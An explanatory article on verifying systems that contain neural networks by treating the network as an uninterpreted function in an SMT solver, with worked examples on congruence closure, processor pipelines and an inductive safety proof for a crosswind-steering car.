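# Neural networks as uninterpreted functions in SMT-based system verification

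## What an SMT solver is asked, and how a neural network enters the question

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system does what its designers require. Unlike a test, which tries the system on some inputs, a proof covers all of them. In 1949, as Albarghouthi recounts in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Alan Turing proved that a short routine for factorials always stops and produces the factorial of its input. He proved a lemma about each instruction and combined the lemmas into a proof of the whole routine, a pattern that proofs of programs still follow.

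The pattern needs a program whose parts have a meaning. An engineer can state the purpose of an instruction that adds a car's velocity to its position, and prove that the instruction fulfils it. A trained neural network is also a program, but its parts are thousands or millions of numbers that a training procedure adjusted until the outputs fitted the data. Nobody chose any one of these numbers for a reason, so there is no lemma to prove about it. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, call such a component sub-symbolic, meaning that it stores what it has learned as numerical values and cannot be broken into parts that a person could interpret. An engineer who builds a network into a car can therefore prove all the surrounding code correct and still have no proof about the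 call to the network, which decides how the car steers.

One way around the difficulty is to leave the network's inner workings out of the proof. The engineer represents the network in an automatic prover, called an SMT solver, as an uninterpreted function, which is a symbol such as *f* with input and output types but no definition. Usually the engineer adds a contract, which states that whenever an input meets one condition, the output meets another. If the solver can prove the system safe for every function that meets the contract, the system is safe with any network that meets it. A different tool can check whether the trained network does.

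### Satisfiability, validity and models

SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its symbols makes it true. The formula "x > 3 and x < 5" is satisfiable, since x can be 4, while "x > 3 and x < 2" is not. "Modulo theories" means that background theories fix the meaning of some symbols. In the theory of real numbers, + always means addition and < always means "less than", so the solver can choose only the value of x. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) defines the common input language of these solvers and lists among the usual background theories several kinds of arithmetic, arrays, strings, floating-point numbers and uninterpreted functions. Each theory has a specialised reasoning method, so in practice an SMT solver is faster on such formulas than a general-purpose theorem prover.

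Every symbol in a query has a type, which the standard calls a sort: Int for whole numbers, Real for real numbers, Bool for true and false. A function symbol comes with the types of its arguments and of its result. A choice of meanings for all the open symbols that makes the formula true is a model of the formula. (Machine-learning engineers also call a trained network a model; in logic the word has only this other sense.)

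Engineers usually want to know that a property always holds, rather than whether something can happen. A formula that holds in every model of the theory is called valid, and a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. An engineer can therefore prove a claim by giving its negation to a satisfiability solver, and the claim is proved if the solver reports that the negation is unsatisfiable.

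Take a car whose true position *p* lies between −3 and 3, and a position sensor whose error *e* is at most 0.25 in either direction. The claim is that the reading, p + e, never exceeds 3.25. The query consists of two assumptions and the negated claim:

```
-3 <= p <= 3
-0.25 <= e <= 0.25
p + e > 3.25
```

Adding the two upper bounds gives p + e ≤ 3.25, which contradicts the last line. The solver therefore returns "unsat", and the claim holds for all infinitely many pairs of *p* and *e*. If the engineer had claimed a limit of 3.2 instead, the last line would be p + e > 3.2, and the solver would return "sat". On request, it would also print a model, such as p = 3 and e = 0.25. Such a model is a counterexample, a concrete situation in which the claim fails, and it often helps the engineer more than a proof.

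Solvers have a third answer, "unknown", for when time runs out or the method is incomplete. How often it occurs depends on the kind of formula. One procedure can always reach an answer for formulas over the real numbers with addition, multiplication and comparison, but Barrett and colleagues point out that solvers can run much faster on narrower classes, such as linear inequalities without quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"). The three-line query above belongs to that fast class. Formulas with sines and exponentials, which are common in the physics of vehicles, fall outside the classes that a procedure can always decide.

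### What a ReLU network computes

A neural network is a function that takes a list of real numbers and returns another. Internally, it is a graph of small operations called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number (a weight), adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, x) and so replaces negative numbers with zero. Albarghouthi's simplest example is a network that computes max(0, 2x + 1), which returns 3 for the input 1 and 0 for the input −1.

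Larger networks arrange their neurons in layers. In a feed-forward network, numbers pass from the input layer through one or more hidden layers to the output layer, and never back. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the trained network is an ordinary mathematical function with a very long formula.

A small network built by hand will be useful below. It has two inputs, x and y, two hidden neurons and one output:

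```
h1 = max(0, y - 2x)
h2 = max(0, 2x - y)
output = h1 - h2
```

With x = 1.25 and y = 0, the first neuron gives 0, the second gives 2.5, and the output is −2.5. One of the two neurons is always zero, and the output always equals y − 2x. This is easy to see because there are only two neurons and the weights are round numbers. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, which means it follows a linear formula within each region of its inputs, and the formula can change where a neuron goes from zero to positive. Trained networks have too many regions for anyone to work out what the function does by inspection.

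### The world, the software and the network

Daggitt and colleagues represent a system that contains a neural network as *W(S(N))*, where *N* is the network, *S* is the conventional software that prepares the network's inputs and acts on its outputs, and *W* is a model of the physical world in which the software runs. The engineer wants to prove a property Φ of the whole system, written Φ(*W(S(N))*). *W* and *S* consist of definitions that people wrote, such as the definition of distance in terms of speed and time, and ordinary proof methods work on them but not on *N*.

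The same division applies beyond vehicles. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, uses it and looks for a property of an opaque function that would imply the main safety property. The network has several inputs that reflect how unwell the patient is, but the safety theorem depends only on the concentration. The proof can therefore hold the other inputs fixed and treat the network as an unknown function from one real number to one real number. The property required of the network is linear, and a conventional proof tool handles all the non-linear modelling of the system.

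### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt and colleagues explain the method with an example that originated in *The Use of a Formal Simulator to Verify a Simple Real Time Control Program* (Boyer, Green and Moore, 1990). The program in that paper steers a vehicle along a straight course while a variable wind blows from the side. Boyer, Green and Moore used a mechanical theorem prover to prove that the simulated vehicle never gets more than three units from the course, and that it returns to the course if the wind holds steady for at least four sampling intervals.

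That program contained no neural network, and the proof shows how much easier verification is without one. Imandra, the company behind the theorem prover of the same name, has published a reconstruction in which all quantities are whole numbers and the wind changes by −1, 0 or 1 at each interval. The controller receives only the signs of the current and previous positions, so it has at most nine possible inputs. The proof lists thirteen good combinations of the vehicle's position and sideways drift, and shows that every step from a good combination leads to another good one. None of the thirteen is more than three units off course, so a vehicle that starts in one of them stays within three units of its course for every possible history of the wind. When the engineers put a mistake into the controller, the prover returned a counterexample in which the wind increased by 1 three times in a row.

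In the modern version a neural network takes the place of the hand-written controller. The car drives along a road of width 6, and its position *p* is its distance from the centre line, positive on one side and negative on the other. The wind speed *w* is the distance by which the wind pushes the car sideways in one time step, and *v* is the car's own sideways velocity. The sensor reading is *s*. At each step the wind shifts, the car moves, the sensor measures the new position with some error e', and the software passes the new and the previous reading to the controller *f*, whose output it adds to the velocity. With a prime for the new value of each quantity, one step is:

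```
w' = w + shift
p' = p + v + w'
s' = p' + e'
v' = v + f(s', s)
```

The shift is at most 1 in size and the sensor error at most 0.25. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) start every quantity at zero, so the car begins in the middle of the road with no sideways motion and no wind. The car is on the road as long as −3 ≤ p ≤ 3. The safety claim is that the car is still on the road after any number of steps, for every sequence of shifts and errors within the limits.

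The first three equations describe the world. The fourth describes the software, except for the value of *f*, which the network computes. In a later version of the example, in *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024), the code between the sensor and the network also rescales each reading from the range −4 to 4 metres to the range 0 to 1, because networks learn better from inputs in a standard range.

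For a short example run of the equations, let *f* be the hand-built network from above, with the new reading as x and the previous one as y, and let the wind increase by 1 at each step.

| Step | Shift | Error | Wind w | Position p | Reading s | Output of f | Velocity v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −2.25 |
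| 3 | 1 | −0.25 | 3 | 1.25 | 1 | −1.5 | −3.75 |

The car wanders but stays well inside the road. With a controller that always returns 0, the same wind moves the car to positions 1, 3 and then 6, which is three units beyond the edge. An SMT solver can find this failure without anyone guessing the wind. With f = 0, the position after three steps is three times the first shift, plus twice the second, plus the third, so the solver only has to find shifts between −1 and 1 that make this sum larger than 3 or smaller than −3.

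A query of that kind covers three steps, but the claim covers any number of steps. Daggitt and colleagues call such a result an infinite time-horizon guarantee. Automatic tools can analyze a network and its environment together over time, but their guarantees usually cover only a bounded number of steps, and the tools slow down rapidly as the system or the time span grows.

The physical model is crude. Time advances in discrete steps, and both the wind and the car's velocity can grow without limit. The task is also easy for a network. In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues trained one with three layers and over 20,000 nodes, which they acknowledged was far larger than the task required, because they wanted a network too large for anyone to copy into a theorem prover by hand. They also point out that a more realistic controller, which might have to steer through waypoints or avoid parts of the road,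 would have more inputs, but the safety claim would stay the same.

### Three ways to treat *f*

The fourth equation contains *f*, and someone must decide what to give the solver in its place before the solver can work on the system.

- **Write out the formula.** The query gets a variable for the value of each neuron and a constraint for each weighted sum and each ReLU, the encoding that *MUC-G4* (2025) describes in general and that *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) works through on a toy network with two hidden neurons.
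- **Leave *f* uninterpreted.** The query declares only that *f* takes two real numbers and returns one, and the solver may give it any meaning that respects congruence, the rule that equal inputs give equal outputs.
- **Leave *f* uninterpreted and add a contract.** The query contains the same bare declaration together with a condition that ties the outputs of *f* to its inputs, and the solver may choose only among the functions that satisfy the condition.

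The written-out formula is exact, but it brings the whole network into the proof. This soon becomes a problem in interactive theorem provers, the tools Daggitt and colleagues use for the car, in which a person builds a proof and a small program checks it. PyTorch, a common framework for building networks, has about 3,500 operators, but the earlier attempts to represent a trained network inside such a prover supported three. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside one had a few hundred neurons.

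When a bare symbol *f* replaces the network, the network's size no longer matters. Microsoft's *Uninterpreted Functions and Constants*, a guide to the solver Z3, explains that uninterpreted functions allow any interpretation consistent with the constraints. An "unsat" answer therefore rules out failure for every such function, including any network trained later. For the car, though, the solver would never answer "unsat" to a query without a contract, because *f* could be the function that always returns 0, which puts the car off the road in three steps.

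The contract excludes functions of that sort. In the notation of Daggitt and colleagues, with ψ for the contract, the safety of the system then follows from two statements:

```
ψ(N)
for every f:  if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f)))
```

The first line is about only the trained network, while the second is about the car, the wind and the software, but not the network's weights. *Exporting to Agda*, a tutorial for Daggitt and colleagues' contract language Vehicle, shows how little of the network remains in the second. In the file exported to the theorem prover Agda, the controller is a single line that postulates a function from two rational numbers to one, and the contract follows a few lines below.

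## How a solver reasons about a function it knows only by name

The declaration "f takes two real numbers and returns one" contains no information about what a network computes. It does establish that *f* is a function, and some proofs need nothing more. The background theory for such symbols is equality with uninterpreted functions, or EUF for short. The University of Washington's *Congruence Closure*, a lecture from 2026, gives it four axioms:

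```
reflexivity    x = x
symmetry       if x = y then y = x
transitivity   if x = y and y = z then x = z
congruence     if x1 = y1, ..., xn = yn
               then f(x1, ..., xn) = f(y1, ..., yn)
```

Reflexivity, symmetry and transitivity hold for equality in general, and only congruence involves *f*. Microsoft's guide to Z3 says that functions in this logic are total, meaning they have an output for every input, and have no side effects. A network that draws random numbers or remembers earlier calls can violate congruence and needs separate treatment.

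Congruence does not let the solver infer equal inputs from equal outputs, since a function can map different inputs to the same output, as squaring does with 3 and −3. It also does not apply to inputs that are merely close. If the car's sensor produces the same two readings, 0.5 and 0.25, on two occasions, the solver can conclude that the network steers the same way both times. If the first reading is 0.5001 on the second occasion, the solver cannot conclude anything about how the two outputs compare, and they may be a million apart.

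### Congruence closure

Suppose *f* is a network that takes an image and returns an image of the same size, and *a* is one particular image. Three passes through the network give back *a*, and so do five passes. Does a single pass also give back *a*? With f³(a) for three applications of *f*, the solver receives the two facts and the negated claim:

```
f³(a) = a
f⁵(a) = a
f(a) ≠ a
```

The solver cannot try every possible function because there are infinitely many, so it uses congruence closure, an algorithm that works only on the terms in the formula and their parts. This query has six of them, from *a* to f⁵(a). The algorithm first puts each term into its own class. Then, for each equation, it merges the classes of the two sides. After each merge, it looks for applications of *f* whose arguments have just become equal and merges their classes too. When no merges remain, it checks whether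 the two sides of any "≠" are in the same class.

| Merge | Reason | Classes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| – | start | {a} {f(a)} {f²(a)} {f³(a)} {f⁴(a)} {f⁵(a)} |
| f³(a) with a | given | {a, f³(a)} {f(a)} {f²(a)} {f⁴(a)} {f⁵(a)} |
| f⁴(a) with f(a) | congruence, since f³(a) = a | {a, f³(a)} {f(a), f⁴(a)} {f²(a)} {f⁵(a)} |
| f⁵(a) with f²(a) | congruence, since f⁴(a) = f(a) | {a, f³(a)} {f(a), f⁴(a)} {f²(a), f⁵(a)} |
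| f⁵(a) with a | given | {a, f²(a), f³(a), f⁵(a)} {f(a), f⁴(a)} |
| f³(a) with f(a) | congruence, since f²(a) = a | all six terms in one class |

Now *f*(*a*) and *a* are in the same class, which contradicts *f*(*a*) ≠ *a*, so the solver returns "unsat". One pass through the network must therefore output *a*, whatever its weights are.

A much shorter query has the opposite outcome. Given f(x) = f(y) and x ≠ y, the algorithm merges f(x) with f(y) and then stops, because no other term in the formula has either of them as an argument. The terms x and y stay in separate classes, and the answer is "sat". Such an answer is reliable too. Manna (2008), in *Quantifier-free Equality and Data Structures*, states the theorem that a list of equations and disequations is satisfiable exactly when congruence closure returns "satisfiable". (Congruence closure is a different procedure from unification, which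 looks for substitutions that make two expressions identical.)

Solvers store the classes in a data structure called union-find. One member of each class is its representative, and each term points, directly or through other terms, to the representative of its class. To test whether two terms are equal, the solver follows the pointers from both and compares the representatives it reaches. To merge two classes, it makes one representative point to the other. Each class also has a list of the applications that use one of its members as an argument, so after a merge the solver has to check only those applications, not the whole formula.

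Congruence closure is very fast when implemented with care. Nieuwenhuis and Oliveras (2006), in *Fast Congruence Closure and Extensions*, prove that their algorithm processes *n* equations in time proportional to *n* log *n*, the best bound known for the problem. When it merges two classes, it always moves the smaller into the larger, so a term's class at least doubles in size each time the term gets a new representative. In a formula with a million terms, this can happen to any one term at most 19 times.

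### The cost of "or"

Congruence closure accepts only a list of conditions that must all hold, but most queries about software also contain alternatives. The car can leave the road on the left or on the right, and every if-statement in the code adds a choice. Manna's lecture rewrites the formula as a list of cases without any "or" and runs the algorithm on each case. This is correct but can be impractically slow, since twenty independent two-way choices produce more than a million cases.

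SMT solvers divide the work differently. A SAT solver, which is a program for formulas built only from true-or-false variables, handles the Boolean structure, and congruence closure checks its proposals. Take this query:

```
x = y  or  x = z
f(x) ≠ f(y)
f(x) ≠ f(z)
```

The SAT solver treats each equation as a Boolean variable and ignores its meaning. It may begin by making x = y true and both f(x) = f(y) and f(x) = f(z) false. Congruence closure finds that x = y forces f(x) = f(y), and returns the clause "if x = y then f(x) = f(y)". With this clause added, the SAT solver can no longer make x = y true, so it tries x = z, which fails in the same way. No possibilities remain, so the solver returns "unsat".

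The returned clause, called an explanation, rules out every later proposal that contains the same mistake. It should therefore contain as few equations as possible, even though the SAT solver may have proposed thousands. Nieuwenhuis and Oliveras record the reason for each merge in a second structure and trace the reasons back when a contradiction appears. In about 20,000 explanations from verification problems, the average length was 14.9 steps, and about 14% contained unnecessary steps. Finding the shortest explanation is NP-hard, so their algorithm does not search for it.

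Explanations also let people check a solver's work. According to *Simplified and Verified* (2025), current solvers such as cvc5 and Z3 can output a detailed proof when they find a formula unsatisfiable, which requires the congruence closure algorithm to explain why two terms are equal. The paper formally verifies Nieuwenhuis and Oliveras's union-find structure with explanations.

Once formulas can contain "and", "or" and "not", EUF is NP-complete, like the problem SAT solvers work on. Every known method can take exponential time on the worst formulas. The uninterpreted functions add little to the difficulty, since checking one proposal still takes only n log n time, but the number of proposals can grow exponentially.

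### Ackermann's reduction

A solver can also use Ackermann's reduction to remove the function symbol before solving begins. The reduction replaces each application of *f* with a fresh variable and adds one congruence constraint for every pair of applications. *The Decision Problem for Regular First-Order Theories* (2024) credits Wilhelm Ackermann with the first proof, in 1954, that quantifier-free EUF is decidable.

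In the image example there are five applications, which become the variables f1 to f5:

```
f1 stands for f(a)
f2 stands for f(f1)
f3 stands for f(f2)
f4 stands for f(f3)
f5 stands for f(f4)
```

The query turns into f3 = a, f5 = a and f1 ≠ a. Five applications form ten pairs, so there are ten constraints, of which the proof needs three:

```
if a = f3   then f1 = f4
if f1 = f4  then f2 = f5
if a = f2   then f1 = f3
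```

Since f3 = a, the first constraint gives f1 = f4, and the second then gives f2 = f5. But f5 = a, so f2 = a, and the third constraint gives f1 = f3 = a. This contradicts f1 ≠ a. The argument is the same as before, although the formula no longer contains a function.

The translation preserves satisfiability. Any solution of the reduced formula gives a table that maps each argument to the value of its fresh variable. The constraints ensure that no argument has two different values, so the table describes a function.

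The drawback is that a formula with *n* applications needs n(n − 1)/2 constraints, one for each pair, or 499,500 for a thousand applications, and a proof may use very few of them. The advantage is that solvers with no support for functions can then handle the formula. *Processor Verification Using Efficient Reductions of the Logic of Uninterpreted Functions* (Bryant, 1999) translated such formulas into propositional logic, which has only true-or-false variables, and tested the translation on pipelined processors.

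The reduction shows that congruence contributes little in the car example. Three steps of driving contain the calls f(s1, s0), f(s2, s1) and f(s3, s2), so there are three constraints, one for each pair of calls. One of them is "if s1 = s2 and s0 = s1, then the first two outputs are equal". The readings are real numbers that depend on the wind and the sensor error, so a solver looking for a crash can choose readings that differ. All three constraints then hold whatever the outputs are, and the solver can choose the outputs freely.

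### Sharing equalities with arithmetic

The queries about the car mix *f* with addition and inequalities, which congruence closure has no rules for. A separate procedure handles linear arithmetic, in which variables can be added, compared, and multiplied by constants, but not multiplied by each other. In 1979 Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen published a method for combining two such procedures while keeping them separate.

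An example from the University of Washington's *Theory*, a later lecture in the same course, shows the method at work. All the variables are real numbers:

```
f(f(x) - f(y)) ≠ f(z)
x <= y
y + z <= x
0 <= z
```

The first line mixes the two theories, because it has a subtraction inside an application of *f* and applications of *f* inside the subtraction. The solver gives names to the mixed parts, a step called purification. With u = f(x), v = f(y) and w = u − v, the query falls into two lists:

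```
arithmetic:   x <= y,  y + z <= x,  0 <= z,  w = u - v
functions:    f(w) ≠ f(z),  u = f(x),  v = f(y)
```

Each list is satisfiable on its own. The two procedures now exchange equalities between the variables that they share.

1. From y + z ≤ x and x ≤ y, arithmetic derives z ≤ 0. Since 0 ≤ z as well, z is 0 and x = y. It passes on x = y.
2. Congruence closure merges f(x) with f(y) and passes on u = v.
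3. Arithmetic derives w = 0, which is also the value of z, and passes on w = z.
4. Congruence closure merges f(w) with f(z), which contradicts the first item on its list. The query is unsatisfiable.

The solver uses only congruence closure to reason about *f* and only the arithmetic procedure to reason about inequalities. This form of the method depends on several conditions that matter when an engineer decides how to model a network's inputs.

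Exchanging single equalities between the arithmetic solver and the solver for uninterpreted functions works only if those equalities carry all the information needed. They do for linear arithmetic over the real numbers, but not always for whole numbers. If x is a whole number from 1 to 2, then x = 1 or x = 2, but neither equation follows by itself. Given f(x) ≠ f(1) and f(x) ≠ f(2), the arithmetic solver has no equality to pass on, and the combined solver wrongly returns "sat". It has to try x = 1 and x = 2 separately to find that each contradicts a constraint on f. Multiplying variables causes the same problem over the reals, since a² = 1 means that a is 1 or −1.

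Such case splits can take a long time. *Combining Theory Solvers* (Bjørner, 2025) shows how congruence and whole numbers can together encode arbitrary Boolean problems without using "or". Let a, b and c each be 0 or 1, for false and true, and require that f(a, b, c) ≠ f(0, 1, 0). By congruence, a, b and c cannot then be 0, 1 and 0 respectively, which is the condition "a or not b or c". A solver can decide a list of conditions without "or" in n log n time if they use only EUF, and also quickly if they use only a simple fragment of integer arithmetic, but the combined problem is NP-complete.

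The method also requires that every satisfiable formula of either theory has a solution in an infinite domain. Types with finitely many values violate this. Over a type with two values, the conditions x ≠ y, f(x) ≠ f(z) and f(y) ≠ f(z) cannot all hold, because x, y and z would have to be three different values. The exchange still returns "sat", so an engineer would get a false alarm rather than a false proof. Networks in practice compute with floating-point numbers, which also have finitely many values, so a query that models them exactly needs other techniques. For fixed-width machine numbers, Z3 translates the arithmetic into propositional logic. The car's quantities are real numbers and its equations are linear, so the simple exchange is enough.

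According to Bjørner, Z3 finds one candidate solution to the arithmetic constraints and shares the equalities that hold in it, without first proving that every one follows from the constraints. If congruence closure then finds a conflict, Z3 backtracks. Listing the equalities that hold in one solution takes less computation than listing those that hold in all of them.

### What a satisfiable answer contains

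When a query with an uninterpreted function is satisfiable, the model has to include a meaning for the function. Bjørner (2022), in *Programming Z3*, gives an example over the whole numbers, with the conditions f(x) > y and f(f(y)) = y. Z3 may return this model:

```
y = 0
x = 2
f = [0 -> 3, 3 -> 0, else -> 1]
```

The function is a finite table with a default value. It maps 0 to 3, 3 to 0 and every other number to 1. Both conditions hold, since f(2) = 1 > 0 and f(f(0)) = f(3) = 0. A table is always enough for a query without quantifiers, because such a query applies f to only finitely many inputs and the values of f elsewhere don't affect the result.

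Now take the car with no contract on the controller. Every quantity starts at zero, and the engineer asks whether the car can be off the road after two steps. With d1 and d2 for the shifts in the wind and e1 for the first sensor error, the query is:

```
-1 <= d1 <= 1
-1 <= d2 <= 1
-0.25 <= e1 <= 0.25
w1 = d1
p1 = w1
s1 = p1 + e1
v1 = f(s1, 0)
w2 = w1 + d2
p2 = p1 + v1 + w2
p2 > 3  or  p2 < -3
```

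A solver can satisfy the formula without any wind or sensor error. It sets d1, d2 and e1 to 0 and returns the table f = [else -> 100]. In the first step the car stays at position 0, and the controller sets its sideways velocity to 100. In the second step the car moves to position 100, which is 97 units beyond the edge of the road. Any value above 3 would also take the car off the road.

The table is a correct answer to the query, but it doesn't describe a controller that anyone trained. Tables like Bjørner's also look nothing like a ReLU network, whose output changes continuously with its input. Still, limiting the solver to functions that some ReLU network computes would not help. A network whose weights are all zero and whose final constant is 100 computes exactly the function in the car's counterexample. More generally, for any finite table of real numbers, some piecewise linear function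 passes through all the points, and some ReLU network computes that function. The counterexample is spurious because its network is not the trained one, and the query includes nothing that would tell the two apart.

### Proofs that need no contract

Congruence is enough when a claim compares two uses of the same network. Suppose an engineer cleans up the code that rescales the car's sensor readings from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1. The old code computes (s + 4)/8, and the new code computes s/8 + 1/2. The engineer wants to know that the car will steer exactly as before. With s' for the new reading and s for the previous one, the query is:

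```
a1 = (s' + 4)/8      b1 = s'/8 + 1/2
a2 = (s + 4)/8       b2 = s/8 + 1/2
f(a1, a2) ≠ f(b1, b2)
```

The arithmetic solver derives a1 = b1 and a2 = b2, congruence closure merges the two applications of *f*, and the solver returns "unsat". So the two versions of the code agree for every network, including one that steers badly.

If the new code passed the two readings in the wrong order, the solver would return "sat" and a table in which f(x, y) and f(y, x) differ. This could be a false alarm, because some networks give the same output in either order. The mistake is real for the small network built by hand earlier, which computes y − 2x, because the inputs 1.25 and 0 give −2.5 in one order and 1.25 in the other.

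Such a proof requires the inputs to be exactly equal. In floating-point arithmetic, two formulas that agree over the real numbers can round differently, and congruence does not apply if the results differ even in the last digit. Sometimes the two programs also apply the function to inputs that differ by more than rounding. The University of Washington course has an exercise in which one program squares a number and another squares its absolute value, with an uninterpreted function in place of multiplication. Congruence does not relate the square of −3 to the square of 3, so the proof needs an extra axiom that changing the sign of both factors leaves the product the same. With this axiom, Z3 finishes in milliseconds.

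### How Burch and Dill verified a processor

Engineers used this kind of proof on hardware long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *Automatic Verification of Pipelined Microprocessor Control*, Burch and Dill (1994) wanted to prove that a pipelined processor executes programs correctly. A pipelined processor starts an instruction before the previous ones have finished, which makes it faster but complicates its control logic. Many designers say most of the bugs are in this logic. A circuit called the arithmetic logic unit (ALU) does the calculations, such as additions and comparisons.

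Burch and Dill represented the ALU as an uninterpreted function, alu(op, x, y), where op is the operation and x and y are its operands. They compared the pipeline with a simple specification that finishes each instruction before starting the next.

The comparison is complicated because at any moment the pipeline contains half-finished instructions that have no counterpart in the specification. Burch and Dill solved this by flushing the pipeline, letting it finish its current instructions without starting new ones. Their program computes two results from an arbitrary pipeline state. For the first, it flushes the pipeline and then executes one more instruction according to the specification. For the second, it lets the pipeline start that instruction and then flushes it. The pipeline is correct if the registers and memory visible to a programmer are the same in both results.

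Suppose one instruction combines registers r1 and r2 and stores the result in r3, and the next combines r3 with r4. In the specification, the second result is:

```
alu(op2, alu(op1, r1, r2), r4)
```

In the pipeline, the second instruction needs r3 before the first has written it. Designers therefore add forwarding logic, which sends the new result directly to the next instruction. If the forwarding works, the pipeline produces the same expression. If it fails, the pipeline produces alu(op2, r3, r4) with the old value of r3, and a solver can easily find a meaning for *alu* under which the two expressions differ. To prove the pipeline correct, the solver has to show that the operands are equal in every case. By congruence, the results are then equal too, whatever function the ALU computes.

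Verifying a small three-stage pipeline took 370 milliseconds on a workstation of the time. The result held for any data path width, number of registers and set of ALU operations, because none of these appeared in the formula. With an earlier method, the time had grown roughly with the square of the width and the cube of the number of registers. Verifying a five-stage processor with six types of instruction, a subset of the teaching design DLX, took less than 66 seconds. When Burch and Dill put a bug into its forwarding logic, the program found three counterexamples in about 8 seconds. Most of the computing time went into handling the Boolean structure of the formulas.

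The proof assumed that someone had verified the ALU separately, and it could not have shown that an "add" instruction adds. An engineer who replaces a network with *f* also leaves the network's behaviour to be verified separately. But the processor's specification contained *alu*, applied to the same operands as in the pipeline, so the unit's behaviour made no difference to the comparison. The car's specification, −3 ≤ p ≤ 3, contains no second copy of *f* to compare with the first, and whether it holds depends on the numbers the network returns.

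## Adding a contract and proving the system safe for every function that meets it

A controller that always returns 100 takes the car off the road in two steps, and a query with a bare symbol *f* does nothing to exclude it. A contract does, and the safety proof then has the two parts that Daggitt and colleagues distinguish:

```
contract(N)
for every f:  if contract(f) then Φ(W(S(f)))
```

To combine the two lines, the engineer substitutes the trained network *N* for *f*. The second line's condition becomes contract(N), which is the first line, so Φ(W(S(N))) follows.

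Different people can prove the two lines with different tools. If the engineers retrain the network, they only have to prove contract(N) again, and if they change the software or the wind model, they only have to repeat the proof about every *f*.

In the car's equations, *f* takes sensor readings in metres, but the trained network takes numbers between 0 and 1, so *f* stands for the network together with the code that rescales its inputs. In 2025, Daggitt and colleagues used three statements instead of two, adding a separate one that connects the contract in metres to a condition on the network's own inputs and outputs.

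### Why "unsat" covers every function

Most SMT solvers cannot quantify over functions. To prove that every function meeting the contract makes the system safe, the engineer avoids the quantifier by giving the solver the negation, that some function meets the contract and makes the system unsafe. The engineer declares *f* without a definition, asserts the contract, and asserts that the safety property fails. The solver then searches for a model, including an interpretation of *f* as well as values for the wind and the sensor error.

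An "unsat" answer therefore means that no function that meets the contract can make the system violate the property. The result also covers functions that no neural network could compute, so it is stronger than the engineer needs. A "sat" answer may still be spurious, as it could be without a contract.

### The car's contract

For the car, Daggitt and colleagues use this contract, with s' for the new sensor reading and s for the previous one:

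```
if    |s'| <= 3.25  and  |s| <= 3.25
then  |f(s', s) + 2s' - s| < 1.25
```

The controller's output must therefore be within 1.25 of s − 2s', which is the sum of two corrections, −(s' − s) and −s'. The difference s' − s is roughly how far the car moved sideways in the last step, so adding −(s' − s) to the velocity cancels that movement. Adding −s' moves the car back towards the centre line. The small network built by hand earlier returns exactly s − 2s', so it meets the contract with a margin of 1.25.

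The limit of 3.25 is half the width of the road plus the largest sensor error. The contract allows any output for readings beyond this limit. This makes the network easier to check, because only inputs within a bounded square matter, but the system proof must show that the readings never leave the square.

### The proof by induction

The condition −3 ≤ p ≤ 3, which means the car is on the road, can't be proved by induction on its own. The induction step would have to show that a car on the road is still on the road one step later, but a car in the middle of the road with a sideways velocity of 100 will be far off it. Such a state never arises in practice, but −3 ≤ p ≤ 3 doesn't exclude it, so the induction needs a stronger invariant.

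A suitable one uses the sum p + v + w, which is where the car will be after the next step if the wind doesn't change:

```
|p + v + w| < 2
|p| < 3
|s - p| <= 0.25
```

All the quantities start at zero, so the invariant holds initially. Suppose it holds at some later time, and let e = s − p be the error in the last reading. The system then takes one step as follows.

1. The new position is p' = p + v + w', which equals (p + v + w) + shift. The sum is under 2 in size and the shift is at most 1, so |p'| < 3.
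2. The new reading s' differs from p' by at most 0.25, so |s'| < 3.25. For the same reason |s| < 3.25. The precondition of the contract holds, so f(s', s) = s − 2s' + d for some number d with |d| < 1.25.
3. The new velocity is v' = v + f(s', s), and v + w' is the distance p' − p that the car has just moved. Therefore p' + v' + w' = 2p' − p + f(s', s).
4. Substituting the output from step 2 gives 2p' − p + s − 2s' + d. Since s' = p' + e' and s = p + e, the positions cancel and leave −2e' + e + d.
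5. The size of this sum is less than 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 2.

The invariant holds again after the step, so it holds forever, and the car always stays less than 3 units from the centre line. Neither the velocity nor the wind appears in −2e' + e + d. The model lets both grow without limit, and the proof still holds because it needs a bound only on the sum of the position, velocity and wind.

Daggitt and colleagues carried out the induction in four interactive theorem provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. An SMT solver can't do the induction by itself, but it can check the step from one state to the next in a single query. In the query, p1 stands for p', and the other quantities follow the same naming.

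```
(set-logic ALL)
(declare-fun f (Real Real) Real)
(declare-const p Real)  (declare-const v Real)
(declare-const w Real)  (declare-const s Real)
(declare-const shift Real)
(declare-const e1 Real)

; the contract
(assert (forall ((x Real) (y Real))
  (=> (and (<= (- 3.25) x 3.25) (<= (- 3.25) y 3.25))
      (< (- 1.25) (+ (f x y) (* 2.0 x) (- y)) 1.25))))

; the invariant holds before the step
(assert (< (- 2.0) (+ p v w) 2.0))
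(assert (< (- 3.0) p 3.0))
(assert (<= (- 0.25) (- s p) 0.25))

; one step
(assert (<= (- 1.0) shift 1.0))
(assert (<= (- 0.25) e1 0.25))
(define-fun w1 () Real (+ w shift))
(define-fun p1 () Real (+ p v w1))
(define-fun s1 () Real (+ p1 e1))
(define-fun v1 () Real (+ v (f s1 s)))

; the invariant fails after the step
(assert (not (and (< (- 2.0) (+ p1 v1 w1) 2.0)
                  (< (- 3.0) p1 3.0)
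                  (<= (- 0.25) (- s1 p1) 0.25))))
(check-sat)   ; unsat
```

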